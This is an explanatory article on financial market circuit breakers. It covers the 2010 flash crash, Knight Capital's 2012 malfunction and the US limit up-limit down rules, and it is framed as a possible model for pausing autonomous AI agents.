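# Market circuit breakers as a model for stopping autonomous AI: pausing a fast system instead of taking it over

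## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second pause

A circuit breaker in a financial market is a preset rule that automatically stops or restricts trading when a measured quantity, usually a price, crosses a threshold. The stop is temporary and leaves the market's machinery intact. Trading often restarts through an auction that gathers the waiting orders and sets one opening price. The United States adopted its first market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. It rewrote its rules after the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in about five minutes and regained as much over the next ten.

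Regulators who studied the flash crash of 6 May 2010 chose automatic pauses over having people take over from trading programs when prices run wild. That choice interests people who work on the safety of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out sequences of actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. These agents can also act faster than anyone can follow, so someone has to decide beforehand whether a person should take over the task or the system should pause when it can't be trusted to continue. How far the market's answer applies to agents depends on what a pause does in a market. The flash crash is a useful case because one automatic pause seems to have worked, while many private ones seem to have done harm.

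### Some market vocabulary

Exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the best offers to buy a stock are for 500 shares at $20.00, 800 at $19.99 and 1,000 at $19.95. Someone who sells 500 shares right away gets $20.00 each. Selling 2,000 right away would use up the first two offers and most of the third, so the price would drop five cents even though nothing had happened to the company. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Depth is the quantity waiting in the book.

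A market order executes at whatever price is available. A stop-loss order becomes a market order to sell when the price falls to a level its owner has chosen. Stop-loss orders can trigger one another, since each forced sale may push the price down to the level that sets off the next.

Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the spread, the small gap between the two prices. They supply much of the liquidity in a modern market. High-frequency trading firms use computers to do this and other kinds of trading in thousandths of a second, and they rarely hold anything for long.

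Two instruments matter here, and both follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The first is the E-Mini S&P 500, an index future that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so an investor who fears a fall can sell one kind of contract instead of hundreds of different shares. The second is SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange. Traders called arbitrageurs buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other. This keeps their prices together, so a collapse in one reaches the other within moments.

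### The sell order

The standard account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. It reports that the markets were already turbulent before the crash. Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost 1.5 per cent between the opening and 2 p.m. Eastern time.

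Buyers had also been leaving the E-Mini's order book for hours. Gregg Berman, a senior adviser at the SEC who worked on the inquiry, said in a speech that October that the book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts in the morning and fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*).

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect a portfolio of shares. The regulators did not name the firm, but it was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. In a statement in *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, from the derivatives trade publication FOW, the firm said its managers feared the European crisis would spread and wanted to cut their exposure quickly. It added that trades of this size "normally are absorbed easily in the market".

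The firm used an algorithm set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes. The same firm had previously spent more than five hours selling the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale, in which people and several programs shared the work and took account of price and time as well as volume.

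The problem was the reliance on volume. Volume counts every trade, including those in which two firms pass the same contract back and forth, so it can rise sharply without any new buyers. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports that about 74,000 E-Mini contracts changed hands between 2:30 and 2:35, and about 248,000 between 2:40 and 2:45. A program that strictly followed its instruction to sell nine per cent of volume would have sold roughly 6,600 contracts in the first period and 22,000 in the second, more than tripling its selling as the price fell.

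High-frequency firms bought many of the early contracts and began selling them within minutes. Between the start of 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the E-Mini fell about 3 per cent. Arbitrageurs who bought it sold matching amounts of shares and SPY, which pushed SPY down by about as much. With few other buyers, the high-frequency firms traded more and more with one another. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. CFTC and SEC staff called this a "hot-potato" effect.

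Buyers who might have kept the contracts could not absorb all the selling. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings for more than a moment sold a net 80,000 or so contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, and the fund manager accounted for about 35,000 of them. Investors who wanted to increase their holdings for more than a moment bought about 50,000, roughly 30,000 fewer than were sold. Both the selling and the buying were at least ten times the level of the previous three days.

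Berman reports that by 2:40 the order book held offers for only 15,000 contracts. Over the next four minutes or so, that fell to about 1,000, roughly a hundredth of the morning's figure. The decline was hard to see from outside because depth close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the afternoon, spreads stayed narrow even while the price dropped fast, and volume was enormous. All three usually indicate a healthy market. The loss was further down the book and became visible only when the CFTC could examine the full order data. The designer of an automatic stop has to choose what to measure, and until very late that afternoon the obvious choices would have wrongly indicated a healthy market.

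### Five seconds

At 2:45:28 p.m. CME's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. A feature called Stop Logic works out how far the price would move if the latest trade set off the stop-loss orders waiting in the book. If the resulting sales would carry the price beyond a set range, the system holds the market in what CME calls a reserve state, in which traders can enter, change and cancel orders but no trade goes through. For the E-Mini, the range was 6 index points either way, a little over half a per cent at that day's prices.

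The rule does not depend on how far the price has already fallen. It is triggered by a cascade that is about to happen, which is why the E-Mini had already lost more than 5 per cent in a few minutes without setting it off. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, mentions several earlier activations of the rule in the same contract during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

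When trading resumed at 2:45:33, selling pressure had eased a little and more buyers had come in. The E-Mini's price steadied, then rose from its low of 1,056 to 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53, and SPY rose after it.

In its response to the regulators' final report, CME Group argued that the five-second pause let traders supply "much needed liquidity" and led to the rally, and it urged regulators to require the same device or something similar. CME built the device, so it had an interest in defending it. CFTC and SEC staff describe the same sequence more cautiously. With only one event and nothing to compare it with, nobody can rule out that buyers would have appeared at 1,056 without the pause.

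Still, there is decent circumstantial evidence that the pause helped. The lowest price of the day came in the second the pause began, and a pause does not guarantee that a market reopens higher than it stopped. The better evidence is that the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, into a rising market, and sold more than half of the 75,000 contracts after 2:45. If the large seller had been the whole problem, the price should have kept falling when trading resumed. The change was on the buying side. Five seconds is too short for a person to read the news or telephone a client, so the new buying presumably came from software and from traders who were already at their screens.

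### The shares that kept falling

The pause covered one contract on one exchange. Shares trade on many competing venues, and none of them stopped with the E-Mini. According to times that CFTC and SEC staff published in May, all thirty companies in the Dow hit their lowest prices after the pause had begun, and twenty-nine of them did so when futures trading resumed or later. Most of these lows were ordinary for a bad day, but some were not. Procter & Gamble fell to $39.37 at 2:47:15, 36 per cent below its price at 2:40. Accenture, a large consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures prices had stopped falling.

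Accenture shares sold for one cent because of stub quotes. Some market makers had to keep an offer to buy and an offer to sell in the order book at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this requirement with a stub quote, an offer so far from any sensible price that it expected nobody to accept it. When the real offers had gone, only stub quotes remained, and market orders traded against them. This also happened with orders to buy, and a few shares sold for $100,000.

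Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, about 98 per cent of the trades below the 2:40 price were within 10 per cent of it. But some 11,500 trades were at least 90 per cent below it, and in these sellers received $557,516 for about 3.5 million shares, or roughly 16 cents a share. ETFs made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the security's price before the crash, but sales at 50 per cent below that price stood.

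Berman's team spent the summer interviewing the firms that normally supply liquidity in shares. Mostly, the team heard that prices were moving so fast that the firms' systems hit their own limits on positions, risk and losses, and that the firms could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or came from a fault in the data. They couldn't trade on faulty data, and many didn't want to trade even if the prices were real, so they cut back or stopped. The team had expected to hear about technical quarrels between exchanges, including over the slower manual mode into which the New York Stock Exchange had put some of its shares. Other firms, which usually fill small investors' orders from their own inventory, sent most of those orders to the public exchanges instead, which added sellers to order books that were already emptying.

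Each of these decisions makes sense for the firm that took it. A trading firm that no longer trusts its data should stop, and a kill switch, which stops only that firm, does its job when it cuts the firm's losses. But a firm that stops takes its orders out of the book while everyone else keeps selling, so the next seller gets a worse price, which then trips the limits at the next firm. When the exchange stops all trading, no one can sell into an empty book, and buyers lose nothing by taking a moment to check their data. This at least gives liquidity a chance to gather. Berman compared the market to a stadium crowd, where a mixture of standing and sitting leaves "a mess" but everyone can see if all stand or all sit.

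Procter & Gamble's share price shows how far the firms had withdrawn. In the minute before its low, the price was down 23 per cent, and Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying was missing across the entire market. The price fell another 13 points and then rose more than 25 per cent within five minutes. The firms could still trade, and they came back once they had checked their data and systems. By 3:00 most shares had returned to prices that CFTC and SEC staff regarded as true consensus values. In effect the share market did get a pause, but it was uneven and lasted about a quarter of an hour, and trading continued during it.

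### Why the market-wide halts did not fire

The United States already had a rule that stopped all share trading when the Dow fell by 10, 20 or 30 per cent. The Dow lost about 9 per cent at its worst on 6 May, so neither the share halts nor the matching limits on index futures took effect, as CME Group pointed out four days later. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because only the 20 and 30 per cent levels applied after 2:30 p.m.

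The market-wide rule was designed for a crash like that of 1987, when the whole market sank over a day. Its trigger was an average of thirty large companies, which moves very little when a smaller share or ETF drops to a cent, so it did not detect most of the wild prices of 6 May. In May 2010 the staffs of both commissions already called for a review of the rule, and they expected the exchanges to propose new pauses for individual shares.

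### Disputes over the cause

CME Group immediately objected to the regulators' emphasis on a single sell order, saying that the fund manager had made less than 5 per cent of all E-Mini sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. Berman answered that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved. That change took several minutes to spread, he argued, so there was no reason to expect the order's individual trades to track the price.

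Economists working with the CFTC, including Andrei Kirilenko, studied records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They concluded that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by competing with slower traders for immediate execution. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY, which in their analysis broke down shortly before the steepest part of the fall and cut the futures market off from buyers elsewhere.

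In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts that included fraud and market manipulation. Prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he planned to cancel, in this case large sell orders that made the market seem to have more sellers than it did. On the day of the crash, his program kept about $200 million of these orders in the market and changed them about 19,000 times. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance of orders in the futures market. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. Critics doubted that one man at home had crashed the US stock market, and most researchers treat him as one of several contributors.

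Most of the differences between these accounts have little bearing on the pause, because the Stop Logic rule did not depend on who was selling or why. It reacted to an order book too thin to absorb the next set of orders, and in every account the book was running thin by 2:45. Menkveld and Yueshen's account does bear on the pause. If the E-Mini fell because its link to other markets had broken, the five seconds may have helped partly by giving arbitrageurs time to reconnect them, and a pause might do less for a market that has no other market to draw buyers from.

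## Pausing, taking over and shutting down

The five-second pause in the E-Mini was one of several responses to runaway prices on 6 May 2010. Trading firms switched off their own programs, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) handed trading in some shares to people on its floor, and exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. All of these stopped the machines in a loose sense, but they differ in who has to decide, how quickly, and how much work is left afterwards.

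Restricting a system means blocking some of its actions and allowing the rest. A price band does this in a share market by forbidding trades outside a set range around a recent price. Pausing stops the activity for a while, leaves the system intact and ends in a restart. Taking over means a person continues the task in the machine's place, as when a broker turns off a selling program and sells the remaining shares by telephone. Killing stops the activity of one firm or system, and the kill switch has no mechanism for restarting it. Reversing undoes what the system has already done, which in a market means cancelling trades.

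| Response | Who decides, and when | How fast it acts | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Regulators and exchanges set the limit beforehand, and software checks each order against it | Before the order trades | Decide what happens if prices stay stuck at the limit |
| Pausing | Regulators and exchanges set the trigger and the length beforehand | Almost at once | Check the data, send in orders, restart |
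| Taking over | A person at the time, though an automatic rule may call that person in | At human speed, from seconds to hours | Do the task until the machine can have it back |
| Killing | Usually the firm at the time, sometimes a loss limit that it set earlier | At once, after someone decides | Find the fault, deal with whatever the firm holds, decide whether to restart |
| Reversing | Exchange officials afterwards, under published rules | Hours | Work out who now owes what to whom |

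Reversing an action sounds like the most complete remedy. An exchange can reverse a trade by striking it from the record, but this can cause problems for later trades that depended on it. Suppose someone bought a share for one cent and sold it a minute later for $40. If the exchange cancels only the first trade, that person still owes the second buyer a share but no longer has one to deliver.

Machine-learning researchers also use "circuit breaker" for an unrelated technique that interrupts a language model's internal processing when it is heading towards harmful output.

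### The decision comes before the crisis

An automatic trading halt applies a rule that people have set in advance. By the autumn of 2010 the US exchanges had a rule of this kind, a circuit breaker, for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), if a share's price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, exchanges across the country had to stop trading it for five minutes. Software measured the price and applied the rule, so nobody had to judge on the day whether the move made sense.

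A preset rule can pause a market faster than an official can. It also avoids the risk of hesitation, since an official who has to decide in the middle of a crash may wait for more information or worry about being blamed for stopping a market that was about to recover. Traders also know in advance what will happen and when. But the rule applies whether or not there is a good reason for the price move. A share that jumps 10 per cent because another company has offered to buy it sets off the same pause as a share whose buyers have vanished.

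An unnecessary short pause does little harm, since it stops trading in a single share for only five minutes. A kill switch used by mistake can shut a firm out of the market for the day, and a trade cancelled by mistake takes money from somebody who traded honestly. This is probably why markets let software order pauses but mostly leave kill switches and cancellations to people.

A trading pause gives people time to act. In May 2010, CFTC and SEC staff wrote that pauses in single shares should give all available sources of liquidity, both manual and automated, a chance to meet a sudden surge of orders. In five minutes, a trader can look for news, call a client, check whether a data feed has failed or change a program's settings. None of this involves trading in the program's place, and the programs resume trading when the pause ends.

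### Slow trading in New York

The NYSE had its own mechanism on 6 May, which falls between two of the categories. Unlike its electronic rivals, the exchange still had people on a trading floor, and each share listed there had a designated market maker, a firm responsible for keeping trading in it orderly. If a share's price moved too far too quickly, it reached a liquidity replenishment point, and automatic trading in that share stopped on the NYSE. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* describes the electronic market turning into an auction for a time so that others could offer to trade. WatersTechnology's *Industry Seeks Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* calls this an auction, or manual, mode.

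A preset rule started the process, as with a circuit breaker, and people then did part of the computer's job. Slides that SEC and CFTC (2010) staff showed later that month indicate that the number of replenishment points rose between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall.

The manual mode had a weakness because it covered only the NYSE, while the same shares kept trading at full speed on other exchanges and private venues. US rules normally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing, but they protect only quotes that a computer can trade against immediately. Under NYSE rule text, the exchange marked its quote as "non-firm" when a replenishment point had made it unavailable for automatic trading. If the NYSE had a buyer at $60 in manual mode and the best buyer elsewhere offered $50, a program told to sell immediately could sell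 at $50 without waiting for the NYSE's buyer.

Larry Leibowitz, then chief operating officer of the NYSE's parent company, criticised electronic markets in *NYSE: Blame Electronic Trading for Stocks Plunge*, a Bloomberg report by Nagi and Miller. He said they had no real way to recognise a mistaken order or to slow it down until buyers arrived, and that they had traded straight through the slower NYSE. He was defending his own exchange against its competitors. Critics of the replenishment points argued instead that the points had made prices swing more by pushing orders away from the NYSE, which reduced the total liquidity available.

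CFTC and SEC staff set out both positions in May without choosing between them. Both could be right, since the NYSE floor may well have gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling there, while impatient sellers went elsewhere and never met those buyers. Neither effect was likely the main cause of the crash, because the trading firms that Berman's team interviewed mostly gave other reasons for pulling back.

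Orders could also bypass a slow exchange under a provision called self-help, which lets an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. In the minutes before 2:40 that afternoon, the electronic exchanges Nasdaq and BATS both did this to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for almost all ETFs. Self-help is a sensible precaution against a broken computer. But together with the treatment of non-firm quotes, it meant that the share market was built to route orders around any slow exchange, whether the cause was a fault or a deliberate attempt to calm trading.

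The NYSE's operators reasonably suggested that market-wide circuit breakers could prevent a repeat. A rule can extend a pause to every venue, but the electronic exchanges could not have adopted the NYSE's manual mode because they had no trading floor with people to do the work. The NYSE later retired its replenishment points when national price limits were about to replace them. WatersTechnology reports that the exchange still thought the replenishment points had been of real benefit and called them a selling point for investors and listed companies.

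Trading elsewhere when an exchange stops can also be harmless. On 8 July 2015 a technical fault led the NYSE to suspend all its trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes. According to the SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016), the day's total volume in the shares of NYSE-listed companies was well within the usual range for that year, because other venues, especially other exchanges, took up the trading. This served investors well, since one exchange had broken down and the market was otherwise healthy. But if the suspension had been meant to give traders time to think, it would have achieved almost nothing.

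### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When Knight Capital's automated system failed, people were watching it from the first minutes and had the power to disconnect it. Knight was a New Jersey broker whose trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the agency's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

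Many of Knight's orders passed through a program called SMARS, which split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to whichever venues had shares on offer. In late July 2012 Knight was installing new SMARS code for an NYSE scheme for small investors' orders that would start on 1 August. A technician copied the code to only seven of the program's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

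The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped sending child orders when a counter of the shares traded showed that the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, any order that activated Power Peg would set off an endless stream of child orders.

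From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before trading began, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them, so nobody acted on the warning.

In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares, an average of roughly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff saw at the opening that positions were building up in an internal account, which held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's unfilled order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading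 was heavy. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

Knight let SMARS keep trading while its technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. They presumably suspected the latest change, which is usually sensible when a program has just failed. But the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so further customer orders triggered it there too.

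If the router had been disconnected, the removal would have done no immediate damage, and the team could have made the same wrong guess, tested it and tried again. Unlike all five responses, a live repair leaves the system with its full power to act while people experiment on it, and every wrong guess costs money. This is a strong argument for stopping first, even when the people on the spot are competent and think they are close to an answer.

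People taking over from SMARS couldn't have kept up with its 1,500 trades a second. But it was only supposed to handle a few hundred small customer orders. If Knight had shut SMARS down early, staff could probably have handled those orders by hand or through another broker.

The SEC's order does not explain why nobody disconnected the router, SMARS. SMARS handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, so disconnecting it would have held up many legitimate orders, and technicians might well have hesitated to do that on their own authority. The SEC criticised Knight for giving them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of the firm's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, which took effect when their results passed a set limit, but Knight had not applied the idea to the router.

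A price-based circuit breaker would have been a poor substitute. The SEC counts 37 shares whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight did more than half of the trading. The single-share rule of 2010 required a move of that size within five minutes, but Knight's trading lasted 45 minutes, so a price could move that far without triggering the rule. The firm's own order counts were a much better signal. Its router, SMARS, had received 212 of these orders and sent out millions, and the SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

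### What firms must be able to stop

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have automatic controls that act before an order goes out. The controls must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

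As written, this is a duty to restrict, but the SEC interpreted it as a duty to stop as well. It faulted Knight for not linking its capital limits to its order systems so that orders would stop when the firm exceeded those limits. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges. This was the first enforcement action under the rule.

A rule fixed in advance relieves people of a decision during a crisis, but only if somebody has thought carefully about the crisis beforehand. When Knight reviewed its controls for compliance, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another part of the firm had mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether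 other systems could send bad orders.

European Union law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The rule is in Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supplements the EU's main law on financial markets, Directive 2014/65/EU. In an emergency, each firm must be able to withdraw its unexecuted orders at once, from a single order on one exchange to every order everywhere it trades. This includes orders from individual traders and trading desks.

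A firm can cancel only unexecuted orders, which are still waiting in the book. Once an order has traded, the firm owns the shares. A cancel button alone would have done little for Knight, because its orders were turning into trades by the million and its router would have replaced any that staff withdrew. Someone also has to switch off the program sending the orders.

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and the handbook of its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) still includes them. Article 5 of the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to set out clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they deploy it or substantially update it, the earlier stage at which Knight went wrong.

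The handbook also contains the companion rules for trading venues, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). Article 18 requires venues to have policies on managing volatility, their members' duty to operate a kill function, suspending a member's access, and cancelling orders and trades. European law therefore treats pausing a market, killing a firm's orders and reversing its trades as separate tasks and divides them between the venue and the firm.

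That division matters because a kill switch that protects a firm can help or harm everyone else. The firms that shut down on 6 May 2010 hurt the market by withdrawing their offers to buy. Knight, by contrast, was flooding the market with orders that nobody had asked for, so shutting it down early would have protected the market as well as the firm. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent, so some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

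### The shares that Knight still held

When SMARS stopped sending orders, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, in 80 companies. It was also short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not have and would need to buy them to settle the debt. The rules on short selling require a seller to borrow the shares beforehand or arrange to, and the SEC found that Knight had done neither.

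Knight's long and short positions partly protected it against a move in the whole market, because a general fall would reduce both the value of the shares it owned and the cost of the shares it owed. They gave much less protection against news about any one of the 154 companies. Knight couldn't wait for better prices, because a US broker must hold enough capital to support its positions, and these were large enough to cause what the SEC called significant net capital problems. But selling billions of dollars of shares quickly tends to push prices down, as the fund manager's order had done in the flash crash.

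Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions, about 7 per cent of their combined value and 38 times the later penalty. It had probably lost some of this by the time the orders stopped, because the router had pushed prices up as it bought and down as it sold. The rest depended on how Knight closed the positions. Eleven months later its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm.

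Stopping sooner would have left Knight with smaller unwanted positions. They grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, so if the growth was even, shutting the system down after five minutes would have left roughly $740 million of unwanted shares and debts. That is still hundreds of times the account's limit, and someone would have had to unwind it.

Neither pausing the whole market nor killing one firm's trading program removes the positions traders already hold. But a market-wide pause stops every trader at once and ends with a procedure for resuming trading. When a firm kills its program, everyone else keeps trading and prices keep moving, while the firm is left with whatever the program had half finished, as the owner of a stopped AI agent might be. People at the firm therefore usually have to take over and decide which shares to sell first, how fast and at what price, though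 the program is no longer adding to the positions they have to sell.

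## How the US trading halts work

Two rules can stop trading in US shares automatically. The market-wide halt stops trading in every share when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. Limit up-limit down (LULD) works on one share at a time. It forbids trades outside a moving price band and pauses the share if trading gets stuck at its edge. Both rules took their present form after the flash crash, though the market-wide halt is much older.

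### From points to percentages

The first market-wide halt rules date from 1988, the year after the October crash. All US securities markets were to close for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the current version permanent, describes what happened next. Regulators halved the length of the halts in 1996 and raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in 1997. But as an index rises, a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage fall. When a halt was first used, on 27 October 1997, 350 points was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. Trading stopped for 30 minutes and resumed, and the Dow kept falling to the 550-point trigger, a total fall of 7 per cent.

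In 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, with halts whose length depended on the time of day. These rules were still in force during the 2010 flash crash. In 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, measured on the S&P 500 instead of the thirty-company Dow, and cut the halt at the first two levels to 15 minutes. A 9 per cent fall at 2:45 p.m. did not trigger a halt in 2010, but it would now stop trading for 15 minutes.

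Single shares had no automatic pause across all exchanges until June 2010, when the exchanges began a trial of a five-minute pause after a 10 per cent move. The weakness of that rule was that it was triggered by trades, so somebody had to trade at a bad price before the pause began. LULD, which replaced it, prevents trades at such prices.

The exchanges proposed LULD in April 2011, together with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator. The SEC approved the plan for a trial on 31 May 2012, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, and it took effect in April 2013. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made it permanent. By then, the exchanges had amended the plan fourteen more times and extended the trial six times, and much of the present rule consists of fixes to earlier versions.

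### The moving band

The band depends on a reference price, which is the average price of the share's trades over the past five minutes. It is a simple average, so a trade of 100 shares counts as much as one of 10,000. Two data processors, which combine the prices from all the exchanges, calculate the average continuously. They publish a new reference price only when the average has moved at least 1 per cent from the current one, and each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds. If nobody trades for five minutes, the reference price stays the same. The opening price is the reference price at the start of the day, and for the next five minutes the average covers only the trades since the opening.

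The plan, reproduced in full in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), sets the width of the band by the share's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 covers companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, plus exchange-traded products that trade more than $2 million a day. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else.

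| Previous close | Tier 1: band on each side | Tier 2: band on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

Some funds use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily move of an index, and their price bands widen by the same multiple. A fund priced above $3 that triples its index's daily move therefore has a 30 per cent band.

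From 3:35 p.m. until the close at 4:00, the bands double for all Tier 1 shares and for Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or less. Prices often move more at the end of the day, and a pause then could disrupt the auction that sets the official closing price.

The bands also used to double for the first 15 minutes of trading. When they narrowed at 9:45, a share could end up at the edge of its band without any change in its price, and a securities industry group noted that over 21 per cent of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The SEC agreed in 2019 to end the doubling at the open, even though, based on the exchanges' own figures, the number of shares reaching a limit in those 15 minutes could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. The exchanges expected trading firms to adjust their quotes and keep the number down.

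LULD catches fast price moves but can miss slow ones, because its reference price follows the market. Suppose a $100 share falls by a dollar a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The five-minute average trails the price by about $2.50, and the 1 per cent rule can hold the reference price back by another dollar or so. The combined gap is still less than 5 per cent of the reference price, so the share could lose a tenth of its value in ten minutes without touching the band. LULD, like the 2010 rule, might therefore have missed many of the price moves that Knight Capital caused.

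### A burst of selling, second by second

For example, the stock of a large company listed on the New York Stock Exchange might have a reference price of $100 at 11:00:00, so nobody is allowed to trade it below $95 or above $105. For the past five minutes it has traded about twice a second, always close to $100. Then a fund's program starts selling heavily. The pace rises to ten trades a second, and the price falls steadily to $95 over 20 seconds.

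At 11:00:20 the average covers 560 trades near $100 and 200 trades averaging $97.50. It is therefore $99.34, less than 1 per cent below the reference price, so the band does not move.

By now the program has used up every offer to buy at $95 or more. The best one left is at $94.80. The data processors still publish it, but with a flag that says nobody can trade against it. The program has 40,000 shares left to sell, and they go into the order book at $95, the lowest price allowed. Once the best offer to sell sits exactly on the lower band, the share is in a limit state. The processors freeze the band and 15 seconds start to run. (A limit state also begins if the best offer to buy sits on the upper band.)

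Trading continues for now, and anyone can still buy the shares at $95. At 11:00:27 a buyer takes 15,000, but other holders have seen the price drop, and at 11:00:31 they offer 10,000 more at $95. The limit state ends early only if every share on offer at that price is sold or withdrawn. At 11:00:35 there are still 35,000 on offer, so the New York Stock Exchange, as the listing exchange, declares a five-minute trading pause. Every other exchange and private venue must also stop trading the share, so sellers cannot go around the pause the way they could go around the slower exchange in May 2010.

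During the pause, traders can send in orders, change them and cancel them. At 11:05:35 the exchange tries to reopen the share with an auction. It looks for the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose the orders add up like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 20,000 |
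| $94 | 45,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 |
| $93 | 75,000 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| $92 | 110,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The share reopens at $93, and all 75,000 shares trade at that price. The plan allows a price below the old band because auctions on the listing exchange are exempt from the band. The price can fall if buyers and sellers still think the company is worth less after five minutes, since LULD isn't meant to hold a price up. But it falls in one step, and every seller in the auction gets the same price. The new reference price is $93, and the new band runs from $88.35 to $97.65.

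The reopening auction also has price limits, called collars. Under New York Stock Exchange rule text filed with the SEC, the lower collar after a fall is a set amount below the price band that the share hit. If the band were $95 and the collar were 5 per cent below it, the auction could set any price down to $90.25. If the orders matched only at $89, the exchange would keep the share halted, extend the auction, widen the collars and try again, as many times as necessary. The processors publish the collars and the number of extensions, so traders can see how far the price is from the permitted range and decide whether to place orders.

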